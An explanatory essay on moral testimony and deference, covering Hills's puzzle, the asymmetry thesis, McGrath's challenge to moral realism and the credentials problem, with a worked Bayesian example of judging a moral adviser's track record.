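# Moral testimony and moral understanding: accepting moral conclusions without grasping their reasons

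## What is moral testimony, and why does relying on it seem odd?

Moral testimony is one person's assertion to another that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Most of what people know comes from other kinds of testimony, including where they were born, how far away the sun is and which bus goes to the hospital. Few philosophers object to believing such things on a reliable speaker's word, but to many of them moral claims seem different. Since about 2000, philosophers have debated whether an adult can learn what is right simply because someone tells her, and whether something is missing when she believes or acts on that basis.

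A case that recurs in these arguments comes from the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor likes meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she talks to a friend whom she knows to be generally trustworthy and reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Her reliance on the friend seems odd in a way that relying on the same friend for directions to the nearest butcher would not.

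Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, describes a conversation that involves both kinds of question. A holidaymaker with tickets for a boxing match runs into a friend, who tells him which street the stadium is on, and he sets off. She then adds that watching boxing is morally wrong. He believes that too and goes back to his hotel. He considers her reliable on both matters, but only his trust in her moral claim seems strange.

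The same unease can arise when the advice doesn't come from a friend. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) says that he relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees no harm in it. He then imagines a companion app, Google Morals. The user types in a moral question, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal, and gets an answer at once. Relying on this app seems to Howell a bad idea. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that moral judgments can be objectively true and that quite a few people know the truth about a broad range of them. If relying on the app still seems bad under those assumptions, the unease cannot come from a general doubt about moral truth.

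*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) gives a starker case. Sam is standing by a lake in an expensive new suit when he sees a child drowning. He thinks it would be good to save the child, but doing so would ruin the suit, and he cannot decide. So he phones a friend he considers reliable. The friend tells him to save the child, and Sam believes him and does it.

These cases may not share one fault. Sam is unsure about something nearly everyone knows, Eleanor is unsure about something thoughtful people dispute, and a user of Google Morals might ask either sort of question. Sliwa uses such differences to argue that the discomfort comes from ignorance, controversy or ulterior motives, rather than from testimony itself. So far, the cases are also evidence only of how philosophers react, and experiments are needed to find out whether other people react the same way.

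### Deferring and taking advice

Deference is one way a listener can respond to a speaker's testimony. Matheson (2017), in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, says that one person defers to another about a claim when she comes to believe it merely because she discovers that the other person believes it. Howell's definition also covers why she keeps the belief. Moral deference is forming and keeping a moral belief because someone else holds it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. If Eleanor later visits a slaughterhouse and sees for herself why her friend objects to meat, she is no longer deferring, even though her friend's remark set her thinking.

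People can defer to a moral view without anyone telling it to them. Howell imagines using a future brain scanner to read another person's moral view, which rules out lying and manipulation, and he finds that adopting the view would still be problematic. He says the same about deferring to oneself. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his moral outlook and discovers that he used to think abortion wrong, readopting that belief for that reason seems a mistake. Many obvious explanations of the oddity appeal to distrust of other people, which can't explain this case because the man is deferring to himself.

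How long someone defers also seems to matter. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, imagines someone learning from an acquaintance how far arctic foxes range and that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. If the acquaintance's word is still her only ground twenty years later, that is fine for the belief about their range but disappointing for the moral belief. Knutzen concludes that keeping a moral belief on testimony is generally worse than forming one that way, and that the same isn't true of beliefs about ordinary facts. This seems right, and it somewhat weakens the criticism of Eleanor, since her case ends on the day of the conversation and we don't know what she does next.

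People often ask for moral advice, and hardly anyone objects to it. According to Hills, this is because people who take advice use it to guide their own reflection. They examine it critically and accept or reject it on its merits, whereas someone who trusts testimony leaves the question to the speaker's judgment once satisfied that the speaker is reliable.

Sliwa rejects this way of drawing the line. People often seek advice because they distrust their own further thinking. A couple who want their wealthier parents to pay more towards a wedding have an interest in finding this fair, and more reflection may only let that interest influence their judgment further. Conversely, trusting testimony takes thought. A patient whose reliable doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache should weigh the recommendation against what else she knows.

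Sliwa argues persuasively that the amount of thinking does not distinguish taking advice from deferring, but what supports the belief afterwards can still distinguish them. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, points out that a listener who has grasped the reasons for a moral claim need not change her mind if the speaker does. As a rough test, if Eleanor's friend said next week that she had been wrong about meat, and Eleanor had no other reason to keep her belief, then Eleanor was deferring. By this test, much of what people call taking advice is deference, which is the conclusion Sliwa wants.

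### Kinds of deference

Howell separates deferring in action from deferring in belief. Eleanor defers in belief, whereas a diner who orders the lentils because her friend says eating meat is wrong, but keeps an open mind on whether the friend is right, defers only in action. In Howell's own example, there is nothing wrong with his wearing whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks best, but it would be strange for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he could not see that it did. Most of the philosophical argument concerns deference in belief.

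Deference in belief comes in several kinds, depending on what the listener relies on the speaker for. Howell calls it empirical when the speaker knows more about the non-moral facts. Suppose a man already thinks it wrong to eat any creature that can suffer, and a zoologist who shares that principle tells him that eating octopus is wrong. He accepts her moral conclusion, but he relies on her only for knowledge of octopuses.

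In derivative deference, the speaker applies values that the listener already has. For example, suppose a woman cares about animals but also about not hurting her grandmother, who has cooked her a roast. She asks her priest whether she should eat it, and he weighs the two concerns better than she can. Howell describes the priest in such a role as a sort of moral calculator. The woman may know which of her values he weighed, or only that they were hers, or not even that.

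Foundational deference gives the listener a new value that does not follow from any she already had. For example, a man who has never considered whether animals matter morally accepts, on a friend's word, that killing them for food is wrong. Howell finds empirical deference unproblematic, derivative deference somewhat troubling (more so the less the listener knows about where the verdict came from), and foundational deference the most troubling. Philosophers call deference on the moral question itself, rather than on the non-moral facts that bear on it, "pure moral deference."

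Hills calls moral testimony pure when it comes without reasons, as in a bare "it is wrong to eat animals", but Fletcher shows that even a bare moral statement can convey factual information. Suppose two friends both believe that if fish feel pain when people catch them, eating fish is wrong, and one of them is an expert on animal pain. When the expert says only "eating fish is wrong", the other can infer that fish feel pain and then draw the moral conclusion for himself. He relies on the testimony only indirectly, even though it was purely moral. Fletcher therefore restricts the problem to cases that are both pure and direct, where the listener's belief rests solely on the testimony that the thing is wrong. In one of his examples, a friend says "my cousin did something immoral" and is then interrupted. The listener knows nothing about the cousin and too little about the friend's moral outlook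 to guess what happened, yet he judges that the cousin did wrong.

This is a reason not to use Eleanor as the main example. Her friend may well know more than she does about farms and slaughterhouses, in which case part of what Eleanor learns is factual. Matheson gives a cleaner example. Melanie, a historian, meets Maggie at a party and learns that she is an applied ethicist who has spent most of her career on the moral case for vegetarianism. Melanie asks for Maggie's position but not her arguments. Maggie says that eating meat is wrong, and Melanie adopts that view. Matheson stipulates that Melanie already knows every relevant non-moral fact that Maggie knows. He finds that something still seems amiss, even though Maggie is extremely well qualified to advise on the question.

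### The asymmetry thesis

According to the asymmetry thesis, relying on testimony is problematic for moral beliefs in a way it usually is not for factual ones. The thesis has a strong and a weak form, and much of the apparent disagreement about it arises because some people attack one form while others defend the other.

On the strong form of this view, a mature adult whose faculties are in order should never settle a moral question by pure deference, although she may freely settle factual questions that way. Sliwa argues against a similar principle, which she calls No Testimony. According to this principle, there is "something wrong" when a morally mature person takes a moral belief from someone else's word, even if she knows that the speaker is reliable and trustworthy. "Something wrong" is ambiguous, since it could mean that she ought not to do this or only that doing it has a drawback.

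As Howell states the weak form, moral deference has some fault that deference on other matters generally lacks, and this fault makes it worse, other things being equal. It would have been better to reach the same belief without deferring. It does not follow that Eleanor should have refused her friend's answer. Howell allows that a person should perhaps almost always defer when she could not learn a moral truth another way without substantial burden, since she might otherwise do something impermissible. He is inclined to think the shortcoming lies in the person who defers, not in her act of deferring.

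Fileva's version lies between these. She proposes a presumption that moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent", so it needs a reason showing that it is appropriate in a given case. No such presumption applies to handing over other kinds of reasoning. A diner may let a companion work out the tip simply because it is convenient. Fileva argues that convenience does not justify handing over a moral question in the same way, because people expect one another at least to try to think it through first. Knutzen defends a similar default, and adds that even when it is overridden, a person who rightly defers may reasonably feel a little uneasy about having done so.

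The boundary between moral and non-moral matters is not clean. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (2024) notes that testimony about aesthetic qualities raises the same worries. To Matheson, it also seems wrong to take someone's word on whether God exists or whether we have free will, while deference about etiquette or logic seems fine, even though these also concern how one ought to behave or reason. Fletcher accordingly distinguishes the claim that moral deference seems problematic from the claim that it seems more problematic than deference in many other domains. An explanation of the first claim need not apply only to morality. The word "usually" in the asymmetry thesis allows for these exceptions.

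### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimists hold that pure moral deference is in some respect bad or less than ideal, though not always wrong. They include Hills, Howell, Fileva, Philip Nickel, Robert Hopkins and Roger Crisp. Optimists hold that moral deference is in itself no more problematic than deference on other matters. Sliwa is an optimist, and David Enoch and Linda Zagzebski are usually considered optimists too.

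Knutzen observes that the two camps conflict only when each is taken to an extreme. Hills has written that ordinary adults have strong reasons against trusting moral testimony and against deferring to moral experts, but she grants in the same article that there are probably situations in which a person has most reason to defer. Enoch argues that when the stakes are high, as with the justice of a war, the need to get the answer right can outweigh the reasons against deferring, which is a claim that a moderate pessimist can accept.

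Nearly everyone agrees that it is acceptable for some people to defer to others on moral questions. Young children must defer to become moral agents, and Howell thinks their deference is not bad in any respect. He says the same of a sociopath, who should often defer. Fileva adds people with severe brain damage and people who are very drunk to the acceptable cases.

Some adults have generally sound moral judgment with one weak spot. The standard example is Peter, whom the philosopher Karen Jones described in 1999. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism and can spot flagrant cases, but he is bad at telling whether less obvious conduct is sexist, and sometimes he cannot see why the women he knows call a particular man sexist. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Hills, though a pessimist about moral testimony, reports wide agreement that people may trust it when they have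 good reason to think their own judgment too biased or flawed. The remaining dispute concerns competent adults who have a reliable source and no special reason to doubt themselves. It is unclear how many adults fit that description, since few people can tell when they are biased.

### Hills's puzzle

Since the contrast with other subjects is untidy, Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, prefers to state the problem without it. Knowledge is a good thing to get. If Eleanor could gain some by trusting her friend, how can it be unacceptable, or even peculiar, for her to do so? The question is puzzling only on three assumptions:

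1. There is such a thing as moral knowledge.
2. A listener can gain it by trusting moral testimony.
3. Knowledge is always worth having, or at least it is always acceptable to gain knowledge of truths that matter.

Denying any one of them yields an explanation of the oddity, and the explanations are quite different from one another.

If there is no moral knowledge, Eleanor's friend has none to give, and a standard reason for trusting testimony disappears. This is easy to accept on views of ethics that take a moral judgment merely to express the speaker's attitude, since Eleanor has no evident reason to adopt her friend's attitude. Sarah McGrath makes a related argument, using the oddity against moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If such facts exist and are neither trivial nor unknowable, some people should know them better than others, and we would expect deference to those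 people to be as ordinary as deference on other subjects.

Hills thinks that scepticism doesn't explain why people decline to defer on moral questions. Even without moral knowledge, testimony could be useful for passing on true or better justified beliefs, so the sceptic would have to reject those too. And a person who rejected them all should stop making moral judgments, whereas someone who declines to defer typically does so because she thinks it important to make up her own mind. The second reply is stronger, because a person who wants to work out for herself whether eating meat is wrong evidently thinks there is an answer to find.

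Another possibility is that moral knowledge exists but cannot be passed on by testimony. Hills considers three reasons this might be so and finds none sufficient. Moral knowledge might be a skill, like swimming, that nobody learns just by being told how. It might require the listener to see the reasons, which a bare verdict leaves out. Or the difficulty might be practical, because reliable moral judges are hard to identify. But some moral knowledge consists of plain propositions, such as that one should be kind and not patronising, and it is unclear why a person could not learn those by hearing them. Hills adds that doubts about reliability apply to one's own judgment as much as to a friend's, so they can hardly explain a preference for one's own.

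The remaining explanation concerns the value of the knowledge. Eleanor may have gained moral knowledge and still have had a reason not to get it this way, because she should have been seeking something else. Most recent work takes this approach. Hopkins suggests that a person needs a right to a moral belief, and has it only if she is aware of the reasons why the belief is true. Hills proposes moral understanding, a grasp of why a moral claim is true, and Howell focuses on the character of the person who defers. Hopkins distinguishes "unavailability" pessimists, who think moral testimony does not make moral knowledge available, from "unusability" pessimists, who think it may do so but that using it is unacceptable.

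A defender of the weak asymmetry thesis can consistently keep all three assumptions, because secondhand knowledge can be worth having and acceptable to acquire but still be second best. She must then explain what would be better and why ordinary facts don't call for it. An optimist like Sliwa, who accepts that the cases of Eleanor and Sam look odd, must instead show that every such case looks odd because of some feature that would make non-moral deference look just as odd.

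All these cases involve a single listener and usually a friend or an expert she could question. Moral testimony might instead come from an AI deliberation, a long process in which AI systems reason about a moral question in steps the public cannot follow, and the listener might be that whole public. If such a process concluded that eating meat is wrong, and a society accepted this without seeing why, would everyone be in Eleanor's position, or in a better or worse one?

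## Can you know a moral truth because someone told you?

Hills's puzzle arises only if a listener can gain moral knowledge by trusting someone's word. Whether she can depends partly on how testimony gives people knowledge of any kind, and philosophers are divided between two views on that question.

Reductionists, who usually trace their view to David Hume, hold that a speaker's word gives a listener knowledge only if she has independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. The evidence can be modest. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station knows that local people usually know the way and seldom lie about it, and she can see that this one is sober. She then infers where the station is, as she might infer from a wet pavement that it has rained. Non-reductionists, who look back to Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe what people tell her by default, unless she has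 some cause for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, supports default trust with the example of a young child whose teacher says that Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. The child knows nothing about the teacher's reliability, yet she seems justified in believing what the teacher says.

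According to *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* (McShane 2019), on either view moral testimony passes on warrant in the same way as any other testimony. Warrant is whatever a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. McShane calls this claim about testimony the No Difference Thesis. A case from Sliwa can illustrate it. Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in her class. They insist they are only teasing, but Susan worries that it is bullying and suspects that loyalty is clouding her judgment. Suppose she asks someone outside the group, who says it is bullying. If reductionists are right, Susan needs evidence that this person is reliable, and she may well have some, since she knows that the person is sensible and has no friends to protect. If non-reductionists are right, she may believe the answer unless she has a defeater. Neither theory makes an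 exception for moral answers.

This puts the burden of proof on the pessimist but doesn't settle the matter, because philosophers developed these theories mainly for claims about things like planets and stations, and moral claims might have some feature that makes trust harder to earn. McShane considers and rejects five attempts to undermine the thesis.

Moral testimony might differ from other testimony because moral questions matter more, so that a listener needs better evidence and a speaker has more reason to deceive her. Howell replies that the stakes vary among both moral and non-moral questions. The strength of the rivets in an aeroplane's wing, for example, matters far more than whether it is wrong to burp at the table. People also have strong motives to mislead others about climate change and evolution, but it is still right to defer to experts on both.

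A pessimist could instead insist that the listener must first know that her source is reliable. Howell argues that this requirement leads to a regress if it applies to all knowledge, because she would have learned of the source's reliability from another source, whose reliability she would also have to know, and so on. A reductionist can stop the regress by exempting perception and memory. But someone who applies the stricter rule only to moral testimony still has to answer the original question of why morality needs it.

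### Accounts on which the knowledge never arrives

Hopkins distinguishes pessimists who think moral knowledge is unavailable through testimony from those who think it is available but unusable. Only the first group has to explain what stops the knowledge from reaching the listener, and Hopkins thinks every such "unavailability" account fails. When Howell surveyed the debate in 2012, few philosophers claimed that nobody can come to know a moral truth by deferring to someone else. More held that it is unusually difficult.

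The simplest unavailability account is that no moral knowledge exists. Hills's objection still applies, because people who decline to defer go on making their own moral judgments. Scepticism does pose a narrower challenge, discussed separately below, to people who believe in objective moral facts.

The view that moral knowledge is a kind of know-how is partly right, since telling a tactless man to be kind won't enable him to do it. But people with a skill can still tell others what they have learned by using it. Sliwa compares judging fairness to reading X-rays, where doctors learn through long practice which white blotches are signs of disease and which are artefacts. A patient who could never read the image can still learn from the doctor that he has a broken rib. Similarly, someone who has trouble telling whether an email is rude can learn from a more perceptive friend that it is. If some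 people are more skilled at moral judgment than others, that is a reason to expect moral testimony to be useful.

A third suggestion is that a listener cannot know a moral claim without understanding it, and cannot understand it without access to the reasons why it is true. The word "understand" has two senses here. Understanding what a claim means is different from understanding why it is true, and only the meaning is necessary for belief. Hills observes that a person can know what someone means by "that remark was unkind" without knowing what made it unkind. Mathematics offers a parallel. Fermat's last theorem is easy to state, and many people know that it is true although they could not follow a page of the proof. A listener who could never recognise an unkind remark might not grasp the word at all, but that is a demand for general competence with the concept. It doesn't require her to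 see the reasons in each case. (Whether grasping the reasons is valuable for its own sake is a separate matter.)

Disagreement is a better ground for doubt. Even non-reductionists think default trust is unjustified when the listener has a defeater, and knowing that equally thoughtful people contradict the speaker seems to be one. Sliwa imagines someone who buys what he takes to be a Monet, begins to doubt it, and discovers that distinguished experts have disagreed for years about whether it is genuine. He can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert he happens to consult. Eleanor is in the same position. If she had asked a different, equally sensible friend, she might have come to believe that eating meat is fine. Sliwa concludes that testimony is not a reliable source of belief on controversial questions of any kind.

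Sliwa offers this as a defence of moral testimony, since it attributes the problem to the controversy, not to moral testimony itself. But Sliwa thereby concedes a good deal to the pessimist. If Sliwa is right, Eleanor does not learn from her friend that eating meat is wrong, even if it is wrong and her friend knows it. Many of the questions people would most like an authoritative answer to, such as abortion, euthanasia and the treatment of animals, are controversial in the same way.

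Howell makes three replies to the argument from disagreement. First, many moral claims are hardly in dispute, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet deferring about those seems, if anything, worse than deferring about controversial ones. Second, a listener who has never heard of the dispute and happens to have a real expert at hand could gain knowledge even on a controversial question. Third, if disagreement destroys the knowledge that testimony would give, it also threatens the knowledge a person gets from her own moral reflection, in which case there might be no moral experts.

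The point about the uninformed listener is the weakest of the three. A buyer who never asked whether his Monet was in dispute seems careless, and his ignorance hardly puts him in a better position to know. The point about one's own reflection is the strongest, and Hills makes the same point about doubts over reliability. If Eleanor ignores her friend and thinks the question through herself, she will still know that equally careful people have reached the opposite answer.

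Howell describes an amnesiac who discovers that he once thought abortion wrong. This case raises a similar difficulty, because if the amnesiac doubts his former competence, he should also doubt his ability to find the answer now.

Abortion is an awkward example because disagreement could also explain why that case seems strange. But suppose the man reads in an old diary that he used to think cruelty wrong, and believes it again for that reason alone. This is still strange, and neither distrust nor controversy explains why. An optimist would say the strange part is that he needs the diary.

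### McGrath's puzzle for moral realists

Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), uses the oddity of moral deference to make trouble for moral realism. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the problem with two conversations. Luc asks Sarah, who knows a lot of geography, where Tartu is. She says that it is in Estonia, and he believes her. John regards Stephanie as a moral expert. She tells him that eating meat is permissible, and he believes her on that basis alone. Only John's trust seems suspicious, although if realism is true both women are reporting facts that they are well placed to know. The same paper sets out the puzzle as an argument:

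1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Moral deference does seem suspicious.
4. Therefore, moral realism is false.

The argument concerns only pure deference. When John worries that his annoyance with a disruptive student will make him mark the student's essay too harshly, and asks Stephanie what grade it deserves, nobody objects, because she doesn't share his bias. But people would object if he slapped a colleague at a colloquium for misreading his question, and his only defence was that Stephanie had told him slapping was permissible in this situation. McGrath endorses one response to the puzzle as the most promising and does not present the puzzle as a refutation, though she stresses how formidable the problem is. According to Sliwa, McGrath's explanation combines the difficulty of identifying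 moral experts with a worry about whether actions based on testimony can have moral worth.

A realist could deny that there are moral experts by arguing that moral words are vague, with sharp boundaries that nobody can detect, so nobody is better placed than anyone else to say whether "permissible" applies to abortion. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* rejects this argument because plenty of moral questions, such as whether torturing babies for fun is permissible, are nowhere near a boundary.

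The same paper concludes that controversy explains only part of the contrast between Luc and John. A realist could also say that the two cases differ because one involves a settled question and the other a disputed one. It does seem just as suspicious to take someone's word that capital punishment deters crime, or that God exists. But it is also suspicious if Dave believes that torturing babies is wrong only because Dana says so, even though hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong.

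Its own answer is that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed than oneself to get the answer right. Once the puzzle excludes every case in which Stephanie knows more facts or has a clearer head, she seems to be John's equal, and deferring to an equal is odd in any subject. Two accountants with the same figures and training, for example, should not simply adopt each other's totals. This explains John's case well, but it fits Matheson's example of Melanie and Maggie less well. A historian and a specialist in the ethics of eating meat are hardly peers on that question, yet Melanie's deference still seemed amiss to Matheson.

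The simplest answer open to a realist is to question whether the existence of moral experts makes deferring to them unsuspicious. If there are objective moral facts and some people know them, we should expect their testimony to give others knowledge. But deferring might still be a poor way to treat the people one's decision affects, or a missed chance to learn something. A realist who gives this answer gives up unavailability for unusability, accepting that testimony can supply moral knowledge, and so needs a norm against using it.

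Even if all these answers failed, realism's rivals might not gain much. Emotivists, who think that moral statements merely express feelings, can easily explain the peculiarity, because on their view Stephanie has no fact to report. Sliwa objects that emotivists cannot account for moral disagreement. Their explanation also seems to apply too widely, since it would make Susan's question about the pranks as peculiar as John's about meat.

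More sophisticated non-cognitivists, who also deny that moral judgments are at bottom descriptions of facts, make room for disagreement and lose the easy explanation. Allan Gibbard treats moral judgments as expressions of the norms a person accepts, but Sliwa points out that he explicitly allows other people's acceptance of a norm to count, in the right conditions, in favour of accepting it oneself. Constructivists, who think that moral truths follow from the commitments of agents, are in a similar position. Christine Korsgaard, for example, derives morality from commitments that every agent must have. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, the puzzle arises for her because her view also implies that moral questions have the same answer whoever asks them. The puzzle therefore affects nearly everyone who thinks that people can be mistaken about morality in more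 than a personal sense, and it gives little reason to abandon realism in particular.

### Knowledge that one ought not to use

A pessimist who grants that testimony can give moral knowledge must still explain the norm against relying on it. Hopkins's norm requires a person to be aware of the reasons for her moral belief, and he regards this as a moral requirement. In *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) examine what such norms commit their defenders to.

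Their example is Gillian, a sailor who runs aground on an island whose inhabitants are at war with one another and with all visitors. She wants to do what is right but will keep facing moral choices with no time to think, beginning with whether to shoot a man who may or may not be a threat. She has three devices and can take only one. Two would display the moral beliefs of an expert, defined as someone whose moral beliefs are each significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. The third contains a pill that would speed up her reasoning, so that she could quickly reach the conclusions she would otherwise need more time to reach. If she should avoid deferring to an expert, she should take the pill, even though she knows that she is not an expert and that the pill will leave her with more false moral beliefs than an expert's device would.

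The difficulty is greatest for evidentialists, who hold that only evidence for a claim can be a reason to believe it. If an expert's word is good enough evidence to give Gillian knowledge, an evidentialist cannot accept that she has a further reason not to believe it. The pessimist must therefore hold that moral considerations can be reasons for or against belief.

Reisner and Van Weelden accept that there are such practical reasons for belief but distinguish two types. Reasons of the first type never require a person to believe anything untrue. If a patient will recover only if he believes that he will, he has a practical reason to believe it, and the belief will be true once he has it. Reasons of the second type favour a belief that the evidence counts against. Two sociologists getting married know that fewer than half of couples like them stay together for life, but they may be unable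 to promise "forever" sincerely while believing that they will fail. The pessimist needs reasons of the second type, because Gillian will have fewer true beliefs if she doesn't defer. These reasons would also have to outweigh the evidence together with the moral importance of acting rightly towards the islanders.

Hills resists part of this by arguing that using one's understanding is a legitimate aim of thought in its own right, so a person can rationally pass up knowledge to pursue it. Reisner and Van Weelden reply that nobody can understand why a moral claim is true without believing it, and that people who make a policy of ignoring the best guides to moral truth will have fewer true beliefs. Their reply is strong against someone who refuses expert testimony as a general policy, but weaker against someone who accepts the testimony and then looks for the reasons.

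A pessimist might also say that the norm applies to actions but not to beliefs. A student has reason not to look up the answer to an exercise, and Melanie might similarly have reason not to ask Maggie for a verdict without her reasons. But once Maggie has answered, Melanie has good evidence that eating meat is wrong, and a norm against asking gives her no reason to disregard it.

Most of this argues against a stronger view than most pessimists hold, that expert moral testimony gives a non-expert no reason for belief at all. Reisner and Van Weelden find it plausible that there is always some reason against deferring, though other reasons often outweigh it, but they consider this claim uninteresting. That seems too dismissive. Deferring still has a drawback even when people ought to defer, and a listener who recognises it has a reason to keep thinking after she has taken the expert's word.

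### How much of the claim survives

The latest defence of moral testimony, by Erich Jones, goes to the opposite extreme, arguing that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. On this view, Eleanor's visit to a slaughterhouse could support her belief about meat only with the help of moral claims that other people had taught her. Jones does not argue that the view is true, but thinks it explains why there are no moral prodigies. Children have made real contributions to mathematics, but none has written a great work of ethics, which is what we might expect if people have to learn morality from others. This is weak evidence, because a need for experience could explain the lack of prodigies just as well. Diplomacy has no child prodigies either, and few people would conclude from this that diplomats learn everything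 from what others tell them.

The obvious objection is that the first person to state a moral truth could not have learned it from testimony. If Ugg, a cave dweller, was the first to say that harming one's fellows is wrong, he seems to have had no knowledge to pass on. Jones answers with the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's case of a creationist teacher who presents the theory of evolution accurately without believing it. Her pupils come to know that the theory is true, although she does not, so a speaker may need only to be reliable. But the teacher is reliable because biologists worked out what she repeats, and nobody had done the same for Ugg. Jones replies that every theory of moral knowledge has to explain how people came to be reliable about morality. That is true, but those who think people can see or reason their way to moral truths at least have a candidate explanation, which Jones's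 view rules out as a basic source of justification.

Jones's more modest claim, that testimony is one source of moral justification among others, is much easier to defend, and it is enough to answer the question about Susan. If there is moral knowledge at all, she can learn from a reliable person that her friends are bullying the new girl. Testimony fails to provide moral knowledge only where informed people disagree and the listener has no good way to tell which of them is right, and the same is true of judgments about paintings. How many moral questions are like this depends on whether the listener can recognise a reliable judge without already knowing the answer.

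## How can you tell who is a reliable judge of moral questions?

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by going outside. Sarah McGrath gives this example in a podcast interview, Pierson and Gibert's *Sarah McGrath*. She adds that we can check cobblers by whether their shoes last, and people who give directions by whether they get lost. A customer can compare two cobblers without knowing how to make a shoe. There seems to be no similar way to check moral advisers. Peter Singer is a utilitarian and Christine Korsgaard is a Kantian, so they will disagree about many cases, and a listener has to use her own moral reasoning to judge which of them is more reliable.

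Philosophers call the difficulty of identifying a reliable moral adviser the credentials problem. Listeners who can already tell right moral answers from wrong ones don't need an adviser, and those who can't have no means of choosing one. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good navigator, but, as Pierson and Gibert point out, a poor judge of moral questions is likely to choose badly, because the people who seem reliable to her will be those who share her mistakes.

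In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), McGrath used this difficulty to explain why relying on moral testimony seems stranger than relying on other testimony. In the interview she says that morality differs from the weather only in degree. Unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust, but it is weak evidence because unjust societies have been stable for centuries and fair reforms have caused riots.

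### Is an independent check necessary?

McGrath considered ranking people by how often they answer controversial moral questions correctly, but objected that doing so requires moral reasoning of one's own. Sliwa replies that this would be a bad way to identify experts in any subject, because a question would not be controversial if people could look up the answer. People don't choose a doctor, for example, by asking her for the cure for cancer and checking her answer.

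Sliwa's main reply, which Hills also makes to doubts about reliability, is that the lack of an independent check affects trust in oneself just as much, so it gives Eleanor no reason to prefer her own judgment to her friend's. This is correct, but a sceptic could accept it and distrust both judgments. Sliwa therefore adds that people often rely on testimony without an independent check. A person can test someone else's eyesight only by using her own senses, and can test a mathematician only by doing mathematics or trusting others who do it.

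These parallels with sight and mathematics are weaker than they look. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes McGrath as asking for a check "not itself subject to significant controversy". She also points out that philosophers have long studied moral questions without coming to agree. People with normal sight nearly always agree about whether there is a chair in the room, and mathematicians usually come to agree about whether a proof works. They rely on sight to check sight and on mathematics to check mathematics, but hardly anyone disputes the results. Some moral questions are just as uncontroversial, but people usually disagree about the ones on which they most want an expert.

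According to Sliwa, a listener needs only reason to believe that the speaker is reliable on the question at hand. The listener may have seen the speaker judge well before, got sensible answers to related questions, or heard someone she trusts recommend the speaker. Sometimes she needs even less. A severely colour-blind man doesn't have to rank other people's colour vision, because almost anyone's is better than his. Likewise, Susan, who worries that loyalty may be skewing her judgment, can recognise a sensible outsider without knowing whether her friends' pranks are bullying.

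Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, doubts that such cases involve any moral authority. He argues that people accept moral advice only as far as it fits their own moral judgments, and that the people in Sliwa's examples are talking to a friend to confirm or check their views. This is probably true of many conversations, but not of Susan's if she accepts an answer she was hoping not to hear. Sliwa's reply works well for everyday cases where the listener has a known weakness. It is less helpful to a competent adult who has no reason to distrust herself but wonders whether someone else is better at moral judgment.

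### Deferring to an equal

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of moral deference to cases where the listener has no evidence of this kind. It uses Thomas Kelly's definition, on which epistemic peers about a question are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Philosophers disagree about what to do when a peer contradicts you. Some say you may keep your view, and others say you should move about halfway towards your peer's or suspend judgment, but nobody recommends simply adopting your peer's view.

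Examples of pure moral deference rule out any advantage in facts or clear-headedness. The paper argues that there are no moral experts in the cases that make deference look suspicious, though it doesn't deny that there are moral experts elsewhere.

If that is right, the suspicion should fade as the listener gets evidence that the speaker is the better judge. But Kelly's definition omits one way of being better, the practised skill that Sliwa compares to reading X-rays. Two equally intelligent, unbiased radiologists may look at the same image, and one may still be better at spotting fractures. Two people who meet both of Kelly's conditions might likewise differ in moral skill, and their track records could reveal the difference.

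### What a track record can show

Howell thinks a listener can sometimes establish an adviser's track record and still need the adviser. A listener who is a good judge of some range of values might test the adviser on those values, then defer to the adviser on a matter outside that range.

Melanie is the historian who asked Maggie, an applied ethicist, about eating meat. As an illustration, suppose she first asks Maggie 20 yes-or-no moral questions that Melanie can already answer herself. She thinks Maggie is equally likely to be an excellent judge, who gets 95% of such questions right, or a mediocre one, who gets 70% right. Maggie gets 19 right.

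If the answers are independent, an excellent judge has a probability of 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.377, of scoring exactly 19. For a mediocre judge, the probability is 20 × 0.70¹⁹ × 0.30, or about 0.0068. The ratio of the first probability to the second, called the likelihood ratio, is about 55. Since Melanie started with even odds, the odds are now about 55 to 1 that Maggie is an excellent judge, a probability of about 98%.

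Even if Melanie had started by giving Maggie only a one in ten chance of being excellent, this result would raise it to about 86%. But mistakes count heavily, because each wrong answer divides the odds that Maggie is excellent by six, while each right one multiplies them by only about 1.36. With 17 right answers instead of 19, the evidence would slightly favour her being mediocre.

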